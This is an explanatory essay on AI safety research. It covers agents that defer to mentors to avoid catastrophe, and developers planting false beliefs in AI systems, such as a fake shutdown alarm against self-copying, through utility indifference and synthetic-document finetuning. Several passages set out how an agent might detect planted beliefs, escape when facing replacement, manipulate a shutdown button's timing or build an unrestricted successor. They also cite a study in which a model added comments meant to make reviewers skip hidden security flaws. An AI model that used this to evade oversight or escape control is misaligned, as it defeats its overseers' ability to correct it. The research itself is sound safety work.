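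Like BayesExp, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. By then it accurately predicts the results of following the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's policy ends up at least as valuable as the mentor's, as long as Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded.

In the two-action example from the first section, action 1 starts to give reward at step 200 and the Bayes-optimal agent never finds out. If Mentee's mentor knows about the change and takes action 1 from then on, Mentee will learn of it and eventually get the full reward. If the mentor always takes action 0, Mentee isn't guaranteed to learn of the change and may miss half the attainable reward forever.

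In the 10-by-10 grid with traps, Mentee outperformed the three asymptotically optimal agents. It also earned more than its mentor, who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random, because Mentee could return to a reward dispenser that the mentor had found only by chance. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, a false belief can still lead it to disaster. Mentee's prior probably protected it in the grid by making unseen cells look dangerous. An agent that expects good things to happen if someone blows up the sun has no such protection. It would regard blowing up the sun as the best plan rather than as an experiment, so it would see no need to ask the mentor. A mentor who leaves the sun alone also provides no evidence against the belief.

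### When the pessimist hands over

Cohen and Hutter address this by making the agent pessimistic when it acts for itself. The parameter β again sets how much of the agent's beliefs the worst case must cover.

To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both models were true, and hands over control if this exceeds the worst-case value of its own best policy plus a random positive number. It also hands over control whenever that worst-case value is exactly zero.

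Suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the sampled pair predicts 0.9 for the mentor, and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent hands control to the mentor if the number is below 0.4, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If the sampled pair had predicted 0.5 or less, the agent would have kept control.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among those the agent considers, and that every real reward is above some small positive minimum. They show that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent handing control to the mentor falls to zero. As long as the mentor seems to offer substantially more, the agent keeps handing over control and learning what the mentor's policy brings. Eventually, all the world-models in its pessimistic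 set predict those results accurately. The agent's estimate of the mentor's policy is then no lower than its true value, so the agent will choose a policy at least that good. Neither result specifies how long this takes.

An agent that simply imitated its mentor might do nearly as well as a pessimistic agent and be nearly as safe. But Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could do much better than a human mentor, because people often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns.

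### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's third result, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a given event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it, as long as a program could recognise it from the agent's history and chosen action without much more computation than the agent's world-models already use.

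The proof constructs a world-model, μ_E, that matches the true world-model, μ, until the event E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Since a program can recognise E, μ_E is also among the agent's world-models. Its prior probability is some fraction c_E of w(μ), the prior probability of μ. The two models make identical predictions until E happens, so until then μ_E remains exactly c_E times as probable as μ.

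Evidence can mislead the agent for a while and lower the probability of μ, but this rarely goes far. The chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. So if β is close enough to 1, μ_E will probably stay in the pessimistic set for the agent's whole life. While it is there, any plan whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero. If some other plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent hands over to the mentor. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is therefore at least

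1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, so that μ_E starts with a probability of 0.001. For 99 per cent assurance, (1 − β)/0.001 can be at most 0.01, so β must be at least 0.99999. μ_E can then drop out of the set only if its probability falls a hundredfold, to 0.00001. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. An event that takes 20 bits to specify might have a c_E of around one in a million, and the same assurance would then require a β of at least 0.9999999999. The designers can lower the required β by letting the mentor act alone at first. If this raises the probability of μ to 0.5, β = 0.9995 is enough for the first example.

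The proof relies on a pessimistic world-model, μ_E, that the agent never tests. μ_E is false because real rewards are always positive, and a single positive reward after E would refute it. But the agent declines to cause E, so it never gets that evidence. The same process can keep Rothschild's seller on the wrong price, but here it protects against disasters that nobody has listed, because a broad enough set of world-models contains a μ_E for every event of the right kind.

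Cohen and Hutter also describe informally how this might stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, and in another, it is the operator's satisfaction. Both models fit the observations so far, and an agent that maximised expected reward might take over the keyboard to find out which was right. A pessimistic agent would leave the keyboard alone because it would get so little reward if the operator's satisfaction were what counted. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they ask for more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

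### How the agent departs from its mentor

Even an extremely pessimistic agent does not always behave just like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter found an example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

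Strictly alternating between heads and tails would not be enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, an alternating sequence that starts with tails is worth only about 0.737, because the lower reward comes first. The agent's value from every later step has to approach at least 0.75, so it must choose heads more often than tails. Pessimism doesn't prevent the agent from doing so, because neither action is unprecedented.

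In this case the departure is welcome, since heads is better. But it also limits the protection against gradual change. An observer trying to decide whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads would be unlikely ever to become 99 per cent certain of a bias if the mentor made every choice. With the agent in charge, this is certain to happen eventually. For β close enough to 1, however, the precedent theorem implies that the agent probably won't make the choice that takes the observer past 99 per cent. In most cases, therefore, the mentor must make it, with an ordinary flip of the coin. The agent can create a situation in which a normally harmless action by the mentor completes an event that the mentor alone would almost never have caused.

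### Counting damage already done

Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. An agent that is already in a trap can meet this standard, just as it can be asymptotically optimal. The precedent theorem shows that the agent is unlikely to fall into such a trap, but the performance results would still hold if it did.

Regret is a stricter measure, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning. The heaven-and-hell example shows that an agent with only its own experience can't be guaranteed low regret. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore gives the agent an advisor who never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability ε. The advisor can otherwise be poor. For example, if the agent is choosing between slot machines and none of them is dangerous, an advisor who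 picks at random would qualify.

The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It regularly draws one at random and follows the best policy for it, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it asks the advisor. The agent can therefore learn from the advisor's behaviour whether an action is dangerous. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses remain. In the first, action b is best and the advisor takes it 10 per cent of the time. In the second, b leads to a trap and the advisor never takes it. If the advisor takes b, this refutes the second hypothesis and the agent can use b from then on. If the agent asks 50 times and never sees b, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to about 0.5 per cent.

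Kosoy proves that regret, as a share of the total available reward, shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its regret falls to a tenth, while the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, Kosoy's guarantees nearly optimal reward even if the advisor is far from optimal. But the proof requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and designers have to tune the algorithm to γ in advance.

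Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent needs a way to apply old advice to new cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first studied an agent whose only aim is to avoid disaster. In each round it has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to keep the product of these chances high. Small risks add up under this measure, since a 99 per cent chance in each of 300 rounds leaves only a 5 per cent chance overall. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, asking for help lets an agent learn it even when mistakes are not harmless, and the rate of asking falls towards zero.

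*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also pursue reward, in environments with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can't come back from. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help when its current state is too far from any state it has had help with. Its total regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time. Regret here means how much less the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so early disasters count in full. The mentor need not be optimal.

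This result assumes that the agent can measure the distance between states, and that advice for one state is nearly right for states close to it. If thin ice and thick ice look alike to the agent, advice about one could kill it on the other. The guarantee also weakens quickly as states gain dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on regret grows roughly as the number of steps raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average loss per step takes about 16 times as many steps in one dimension, and about four million times as many in ten.

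### Acting safely with nobody to ask

Mentors are expensive, and there may not be enough of them for every AI system in use. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive for the most familiar input, and similar inputs give similar rewards.

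Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent in this position needs caution. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from familiar inputs is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss in the worst case. Standard algorithms always act in the first round because they begin by trying every option at least once.

They also prove that caution can't always help. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and every input lies 1,000 units from the familiar one. In one possible world the policy earns 1 each round. In another its reward falls by one unit for each unit of distance, so it earns −999 each round. Acting even once loses 999 units in the second world, and never acting forgoes 1,000 units in the first. The agent can't safely test which world it is in. Abstaining throughout is the sensible choice, but the agent may be giving up a large reward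 because of an unfounded fear.

For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero. The agent acts only if the input is within a trusted region around the familiar input and its evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead of it. Outside the region the agent abstains and learns nothing, because abstaining gives no evidence of what would have happened if it had acted.

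The algorithm also requires that abstaining be harmless. This is true for a laboratory agent that leaves its chemicals on the shelf, but an agent that controls a dam could cause a flood by doing nothing while the water rises.

### Golden Handcuffs

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs two unusual parts, a worst-case planner and a sampling rule for deciding when to ask the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) proposes a simpler design. The agent maximises expected reward in the usual way, but its prior allows rewards between −L and 1, where L is a large number, while true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. The name refers to the similar position of an employee who would lose a generous pay package by resigning.

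If the agent gives probability p to a future in which it receives −L at every step, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is one in a thousand when L = 1,999.

Control passes to a mentor in two ways:

- **Safety trigger:** If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
- **Random trigger:** At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks one of its mentors at random, who then acts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

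The random trigger lets the agent learn good strategies that its pessimism would keep it from trying. The trigger slowly becomes rarer. With γ = 0.9, mentors would choose more than half of all actions around step 1,000, about a fifth around step one million and about 3 per cent around step one billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen assume that true rewards are never negative and that the prior gives the true environment a positive probability. They prove that in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's policy is worth at least about as much as its best mentor's. As in Cohen and Hutter's results, the comparison is with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. The agent can have several mentors, and the proof gives a rate of improvement, which Cohen and Hutter's did not.

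The safety result requires the prior that AIXI uses, with rewards extended down to −L. It covers any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the chosen action. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, then the agent never causes E before a mentor does. The proof again uses world-models that copy the truth until E happens, after which they give −L forever. Their combined share of the agent's beliefs is at least about 2^(−K(E)), so a large enough L drags the expected value of causing E below −1. The agent acts for itself only when its best plan is worth more than −1, so it will never choose E. This holds with certainty, whereas Cohen and Hutter's guarantee is a probability that also depends on the prior weight of the true environment.

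The protection continues after E first happens. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors and agent together must have caused E at least 36 times before the agent's own planning could cause it again. If E does happen for the first time, a mentor immediately takes over and can do anything from repairing the damage to shutting the agent down.

Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L that these guarantees require. The table gives the proved bounds for γ = 0.9 and a prior probability of 0.01 for the true environment. The bound on lost reward is higher than the most the agent could lose until the point given in the last column.

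| K(E) + C | Required L | Most safety handovers to expect | Steps before the reward bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 47,000 | more than 10^20 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 48 million | more than 10^38 |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 49 billion | more than 10^56 |

These numbers come from worst-case proofs, so a real agent might do well much sooner. But for any event that takes more than a few bits to describe, the proofs don't establish that an agent can be both safe and competent within a realistic lifetime. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that only experiments will show whether designers can find a useful balance.

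### When precedent is a poor guide

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with a very simple set of world-models. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that large neural networks already approximate the reasoning their agent needs, in which case developers might adapt existing training methods. Nobody has yet shown that the guarantees would still hold for an approximate version.

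Even a perfect version would block good unprecedented events along with bad ones. It would block the first use of a vaccine, for example, or opening every gate of a dam during the worst flood on record. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent may be unable to achieve things its mentors can't. Their measure of novelty also picks out some moments for reasons unrelated to danger. A step whose number has a very short description, such as a large power of two, counts as novel, and with a large enough L the agent will hand over at that step even if nothing has changed.

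Precedent does not protect against harm that the mentor already does. If the mentors who ran a factory always released its waste into the river, an agent that learned from them has no reason to treat this as dangerous. The theorems would at best keep the agent from releasing much more than the mentors ever did. A single mistake by a mentor can have a similar effect. Once a mentor has caused E and received an ordinary reward, μ_E is refuted, and Cohen and Hutter's agent may repeat the mistake whenever doing so seems likely to increase its reward.

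The proofs also assume that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Kosoy builds this into her definition of delegation, and Cohen and Hutter's world-models are given the action but not who chose it. In practice, people might thank the human bookkeeper for reporting a mistake but replace the accounting agent for doing the same. The agent's fear of reporting would then be correct, and the mentor's example would lead it to give up a true belief.

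Ebtekar and Cohen add that mentors must stay safe in situations that other policies have created, and the coin-flip example suggests they may not. They also worry that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor would be unprecedented, but the agent is certain to avoid doing so only if L is large enough for the shortest program that can recognise one.

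## Planting a false belief in an agent on purpose

Although a mentor can help an agent give up a false fear, a designer might want to plant one, because the process that preserves harmful errors would also preserve a useful one.

Suppose a company worries that an agent on its servers will copy itself to an outside machine. The company could install an alarm that permanently shuts the agent down if it tries, but the alarm might fail, or the agent might find a way around it. The company could instead make the agent believe that such an alarm exists. An agent that expects a permanent shutdown if it tries won't try, so it won't discover that there is no alarm.

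This planted belief would work through the agent's own interests, so it could restrain even an agent whose goals had turned out badly. The dogmatic prior shows that, in theory, a false belief can hold an agent to any policy that earns enough reward. The agent doesn't have to be convinced that the belief is true. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5 per step from its normal work, and 0.8 per step from escaping if there is no alarm but nothing if there is one. If it gives the alarm a probability of q, its expected reward from escaping is (1 − q) × 0.8 per step, which is less than 0.5 whenever q is above 37.5 per cent.

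### What a planted fear needs in order to last

A planted fear lasts only if obeying it never produces evidence against it. On an ordinary working day, the agent sees the same things whether or not the alarm exists, so it has no reason to revise the probability its designers gave the alarm. But if a faulty backup program copies the agent's files to an outside machine and nothing happens, the agent has strong evidence that there is no alarm. Training can produce the same evidence, so developers who let an agent try many kinds of behaviour can't let it try copying itself unless they also carry out the threat.

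The agent must also expect enough reward from obeying. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of the alarm values escape at 0.08, and it stays as long as it expects more than that from its work. If it learns that the company will replace it next week, it expects almost no further reward from staying. Its fear of the alarm may therefore fail to prevent escape just when the company wants to retire or modify it.

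Finally, the false belief lasts only if no other source can reveal the truth. Suppose the agent starts out 95 per cent sure that the building has a secret alarm, then reads a list of the building's equipment that doesn't mention one. If such a list would leave out a real secret alarm half the time, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1. After five independent clues of this strength, the probability of an alarm is 37 per cent, which is low enough for the agent to leave.

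### Which superstitions patient learners keep

Designers must also choose a fear that the agent won't want to test. In *Superstition and rational learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) worked out which false beliefs can survive among patient, rational learners. Their main example is the second law in the ancient Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which required an accused man to jump into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house.

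The law seems to depend on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the authorities didn't tell people that lightning strikes criminals instead. If people believed it, this would deter crime equally well, without judges or witnesses.

In their model, generations overlap and people meet at random. Everyone grows up thinking the official story is very probably true, but nobody is certain of it. People remember their own encounters and plan rationally, taking into account the value of what they might learn. Fudenberg and Levine then examine what happens as lives become very long and people become very patient.

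A patient young person who has been told that lightning strikes criminals has reason to commit a few crimes to test the claim, because they have a lifetime to use the answer. Most of those who try find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, so they stop believing the story and keep committing crimes.

An example with invented numbers shows why the river story can survive. Suppose anyone thrown into the river drowns half the time, guilty or not, and that being punished means losing 10. A criminal gains 2 from a crime, and an accuser gains 2 from a false accusation. If witnesses tell the truth, a criminal expects 2 − 5 = −3, so he is better off not committing the crime. A truthful accuser expects −5, because the accused survives half the time. A lying accuser would do better, with an expected 2 − 5 = −3. But the accuser believes that the innocent never drown, so he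 tells the truth because he thinks a lie would lead to certain punishment and leave him with 2 − 10 = −8.

Young criminals in this society do experiment, and they learn correctly that crime doesn't pay. But an accuser can experiment only after someone else has committed a crime, and crimes are rare. If he found out that lying was safe, he would probably have to wait a long time to use that knowledge.

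Suppose a single false accusation would show whether the river is impartial, and people discount each later year by 5 per cent. Someone who is a witness every year should run the test if he thinks there is more than a 7 per cent chance that the river is impartial. For someone who expects to be a witness once a century, the threshold is 56 per cent, only slightly below the 60 per cent he would need if he could never use the answer again.

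Fudenberg and Levine distinguish the two false beliefs by how far they lie from the path of play, which is what happens when everyone behaves as usual. The belief about lightning is one step off the path, because a single person can test it by committing a crime. The belief about the river is two steps off, because somebody must commit a crime before anybody can test what happens to a false accuser. They show that patient learners correct false beliefs one step off the path if the errors affect their choices, but may keep false beliefs two or more steps off it. The second result covers a restricted class of games and shows only that such beliefs last under some starting beliefs.

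Even the river story works only under special conditions. If crimes happen at a fixed rate for other reasons, people who are patient enough will eventually find it worthwhile to test a false accusation. The story also fails if accusers get many opportunities or can create their own, as a doctor could by murdering his wife and blaming a stranger.

An AI agent's false belief that copying itself sets off an alarm is one step off the path, since the agent could test it on any day. A false belief that using an administrator password sets off an alarm if an operator has left it in view is two steps off, because the agent can't test it until an operator makes that mistake. If the alarm only reduced the agent's reward somewhat, the belief about the password should last much longer than the one about copying.

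A threat of permanent shutdown changes this. Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of their players as families or gangs, so that what a dead member learned isn't lost, but an agent that has been shut down for good can't use what it learned. In the company example, the value of escaping is (1 − q) × 0.8 however patient the agent is, so a fear of permanent shutdown can last even one step off the path.

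Copies of the agent could bring the problem back. If copies share their experience and care about one another's success, they resemble one of these families, and losing a single copy may be worth it to learn the answer. Together, they would also meet rare opportunities more often. One that a single agent sees once a century would come up about 27 times a day among a million copies.

### Acting as if something were true

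A designer can also make an agent act as if something were true without deceiving it. In 2010, Armstrong proposed a method for this called utility indifference. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, analysed it in *Corrigibility* (2015), using an agent with a shutdown button.

The agent has one goal for normal operation and another, shutting down properly, for when somebody presses the button. Left alone, it might disable the button to protect its normal goal. The designers therefore add compensation to its score whenever somebody presses the button:

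compensation = (expected value of normal operation if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down if somebody presses)

Suppose normal operation is worth 0.8 and shutting down is worth 0.1, so the compensation is 0.7. If the chance of a press is q, the agent expects

(1 − q) × 0.8 + q × (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.8,

whatever q is. The agent gains nothing by preventing a press or by causing one. For any plan, the total equals the plan's value on the assumption that nobody presses, so the agent plans as if nobody ever will. It can still believe, correctly, that a press is 99 per cent likely.

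Evidence can't undermine this restraint, because the agent holds no false belief for evidence to correct. But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any successor it creates, since it ignores every future in which the button matters.

The agent may also try to control when people press the button. Suppose a project has an even chance of succeeding, with a value of 1, or failing, with a value of 0. If the agent arranges for its overseers to press the button exactly when the project fails, then the project succeeds in every future where the button is not pressed, and only those futures count toward the plan's score. The score rises from 0.5 to 1, although the project is no more likely to succeed. Soares and colleagues considered variants that avoid some of these problems but found none that met all their requirements.

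Utility indifference changes an agent's goals, so the agent's designers must be able to write those goals down. Developers don't specify a language model's goals as a formula, so they can't add a compensation term to it. They can, however, change what the model appears to believe.

### Planting facts in language models

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) describes a way to plant a false belief in a language model. The researchers, at Anthropic, start with a detailed description of a world in which a chosen claim is true. A language model then invents kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news reports or textbooks, and drafts and revises them. Finally, the researchers train the target model on these documents, typically 40,000 of them, as if they were part of its original training text.

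Researchers planted twelve false facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, some were about earlier events, and the rest were plainly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In the hardest test, they showed the model the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely to be true. The model chose the false account less often when the planted facts were less plausible.

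A model could also act on a claim that it rejected when asked. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve a physics problem, but recognised that the law was wrong when shown both accounts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more thoroughly how deep such beliefs go. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They compared synthetic documents with stating the fact in the model's instructions, using the most persuasive of twenty versions, and with editing the model's parameters directly.

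Researchers first checked whether the model used the planted fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, they taught a model that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Instructions and synthetic documents both affected the model's answers, while direct editing mostly failed to.

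Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model would keep the planted beliefs when challenged. They told it that its recent training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the planted belief was true. They also had a second model argue against the belief over four turns. The model often gave up beliefs planted through instructions, but it mostly kept those planted with documents, except for some of the plainly false ones.

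Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken six false beliefs planted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Once the model had settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it.

They also planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for internal signs of disbelief. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones, and always tested it on a subject left out of its training. The table shows the results for facts planted with synthetic documents.

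| Kind of false fact | Example | Under pressure | Did the probe detect the falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Earlier event | A leading golfer turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
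| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often weak | Yes |

A model may still believe a falsehood that a probe detects. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and they suspect that the probe picked up this difference.

Training a new model for every fact is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build one model that believes whatever its developers write inside a special tag in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact inside the tag before each document. They then tested the model with new facts in the tag, counting it as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from.

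On simple questions about the new facts, the original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time. A model trained on 100 facts met it 65 per cent of the time, and one trained on 10,000 facts met it 86 per cent of the time. When repeatedly challenged, however, the models trained on many facts stopped stating the new facts more readily than models trained on one fact each.

Plainly false facts were again among the hardest to plant. Events after the training data ended were also among the hardest, although Slocum and colleagues had found them among the easiest. The training data contained nothing about these events, so the model's answers tended to cite the prompt as the source of the information.

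Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded a model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention its source. They also looked for hidden disbelief with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the tool's output no more often for facts in the tag than for true facts, which suggests that the model wasn't silently rejecting the tagged facts.

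A false fact about an alarm would have some advantages over the facts that failed, because it contradicts no law of nature and could concern equipment that the training data never described. But a model gains nothing by finding out the right temperature for a cake, while an agent that wants to escape has a strong reason to find out whether the alarm exists. So none of these tests shows that a planted fear would restrain such an agent.

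In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. They had also tried to train it to believe, falsely, that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, which in principle would lead reviewers to the flaws. Yet it almost always identified the claim as false when it saw the true and false accounts together, and it also added the comments when the claim was simply stated in its instructions. A planted claim can evidently influence a model that doesn't believe it, at least when the model is already following instructions to misbehave.

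Sutradhar and Roger tried planting facts about a model's own situation to change whether it acted as though somebody was testing it. In these early trials, the tag did not clearly work better than ordinary instructions. They don't claim that the model believed these facts, because it might only have been acting as if they were true.

This uncertainty affects every test based on behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt can sometimes seem to change what a model really believes, while at other times the model may just be playing a role. A company that relied on an imaginary alarm would need to know whether the model believed in the alarm or was only acting as if it did.

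### Whether a capable agent would find out

The main practical objection is that facts are connected, so a false belief may conflict with other things the agent knows. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the planets would move differently, so anyone who knows enough astronomy can discover the lie without running an experiment. Similarly, if an imaginary alarm were real, somebody would have bought it, installed it and supplied it with power, and a capable agent might notice that no records of this exist.

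Designers can choose facts with few connections to other facts and make up a consistent story around them, as Wang and colleagues do. This seems to help with facts as isolated as the outcome of a golfer's negotiations. The story is harder to maintain when an agent works for months in the company's own files. Wang and colleagues expect that such an agent might gradually correct its planted beliefs, but they didn't test this thoroughly.

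Planting a false belief can also leave evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its internal activity, and that simple tools can reveal the subject by comparing the model's activity before and after training. An agent may not be able to run this comparison on itself, since it may not have access to an earlier version. But an agent that helps develop AI systems might have both the access and the skill.

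An advanced agent may also know that developers plant beliefs, because researchers have published the method. Slocum and colleagues report that their planted beliefs persisted in models that knew about the technique, and that the method worked better in larger models. Wang and colleagues found that three Claude models of increasing ability believed the planted claims to about the same degree. Both groups caution that more capable systems might recover the truth, and all the models they tested are well behind the most capable models of late 2026.

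Suspicion might restrain an agent anyway. The online post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that an AI would find it harder to take over if it had to worry that planted beliefs might lure it into a trap, especially if a single failure could ruin its plan. Suppose the escape plan relies on ten beliefs, each with a 5 per cent chance of being a planted falsehood that would ruin it. The plan then has about a 60 per cent chance of success. Since a successful escape is worth 0.8, the plan is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 the agent gets by staying, so the agent stays even if it is certain that there is no alarm.

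This reply no longer relies on the agent believing any particular lie. It also assumes that the agent can't easily check its beliefs and that normal work is still well rewarded. An agent that mistrusts everything may also do normal work badly.

### What the deception might damage

A planted fear may also stop an agent from doing useful things. An agent that thinks copying itself is fatal might refuse to make backups or to move to a new server when its operators ask. Tests by Slocum and colleagues give some reason to expect this, because the researchers counted a belief as deep only if the model applied it in situations the training documents hadn't covered. If a planted fact about cakes changes a model's estimate of a bakery's budget, a planted fact about copying might change its view of backups.

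Training can also cause wider side effects. Slocum and colleagues had to mix ordinary web pages into the training data to stop models from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones. Their own model, which they trained on many facts with a tag, kept most of this ability.

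General skills have held up better. Wang and colleagues planted false information about dangerous subjects, such as how to make certain weapons, so that people who got around the model's safeguards would receive useless instructions. The models' abilities stayed roughly the same, but their score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90. These studies did not measure whether a planted fear spreads to harmless actions, so developers would have to test for that.

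An agent that discovers the lie could also lose trust in its developers. Suppose the company's agent learns that the alarm doesn't exist. Later, its developers train it on documents that correctly warn that opening a certain valve will flood a village. Because of the earlier lie, the agent has a reason to doubt the warning, which makes it less safe around a real danger.

Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern and suggest that developers of a widely used model should tell the model and the public that they have used the method, without revealing which facts are false. A virology lecturer could announce that her course contains some errors, to frustrate students who might misuse it, and most students would still trust her about history. Disclosure would weaken a planted fear, but the fear might still be enough to keep the agent in the example from leaving, since it stays if it thinks the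 chance of an alarm is above 37.5 per cent.

The comparison works less well when the lie concerns the agent's own situation. Developers may want to offer an agent a deal, such as better treatment in return for admitting to harmful goals. The deal would work only if the agent believed their promise, and they would already have told it that some of what they say about its situation is false. Limiting the method to research models doesn't fully solve this, because a deployed model may suspect that it is in a research test.

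Deceiving an AI system may also be wrong in itself. When asked, current language models often express discomfort about being taught false information by their developers. Wang and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models really have preferences and whether those preferences would matter morally. They advise caution about using the method outside research.

Someone who thinks lying is wrong because honest people don't do it could object to planting a false belief even if the agent felt nothing. A defender might answer that developers already give models invented scenarios during tests, and that the original training data is full of errors and propaganda. But a model can check a doubtful claim in a conversation against what it has learned. Planting a belief changes what the model would check the claim against, so it is closer to altering a memory than to telling an ordinary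 lie.

If the company can build an alarm that works, it can tell the agent the truth instead, and any investigation by the agent will confirm the threat. Designers are therefore most tempted to plant a false belief when they can't build a real safeguard, but then they have no other protection if the agent discovers the lie.

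## Which false beliefs last: evidence from people and organisations

People pick up lasting false beliefs on their own, although designers have to work hard to plant one. In theory, false fears should last longer than false hopes, because learners act on their hopes and discover they were wrong. Real learners also forget, lose interest and copy one another, so the theory might not describe them well, and psychologists and management researchers have tested whether it does.

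Mark Twain observed that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but won't jump on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) gave the name "hot stove effect" to the lasting bias that arises when a bad experience stops a learner from trying an option again. The paper showed that learning alone can explain why people and organisations so often seem to dislike risk and change, which is usually attributed to temperament or culture. A learner that repeats whatever has worked gives up on options that happen to look bad at first, and the resulting bias is strongest against risky and new options.

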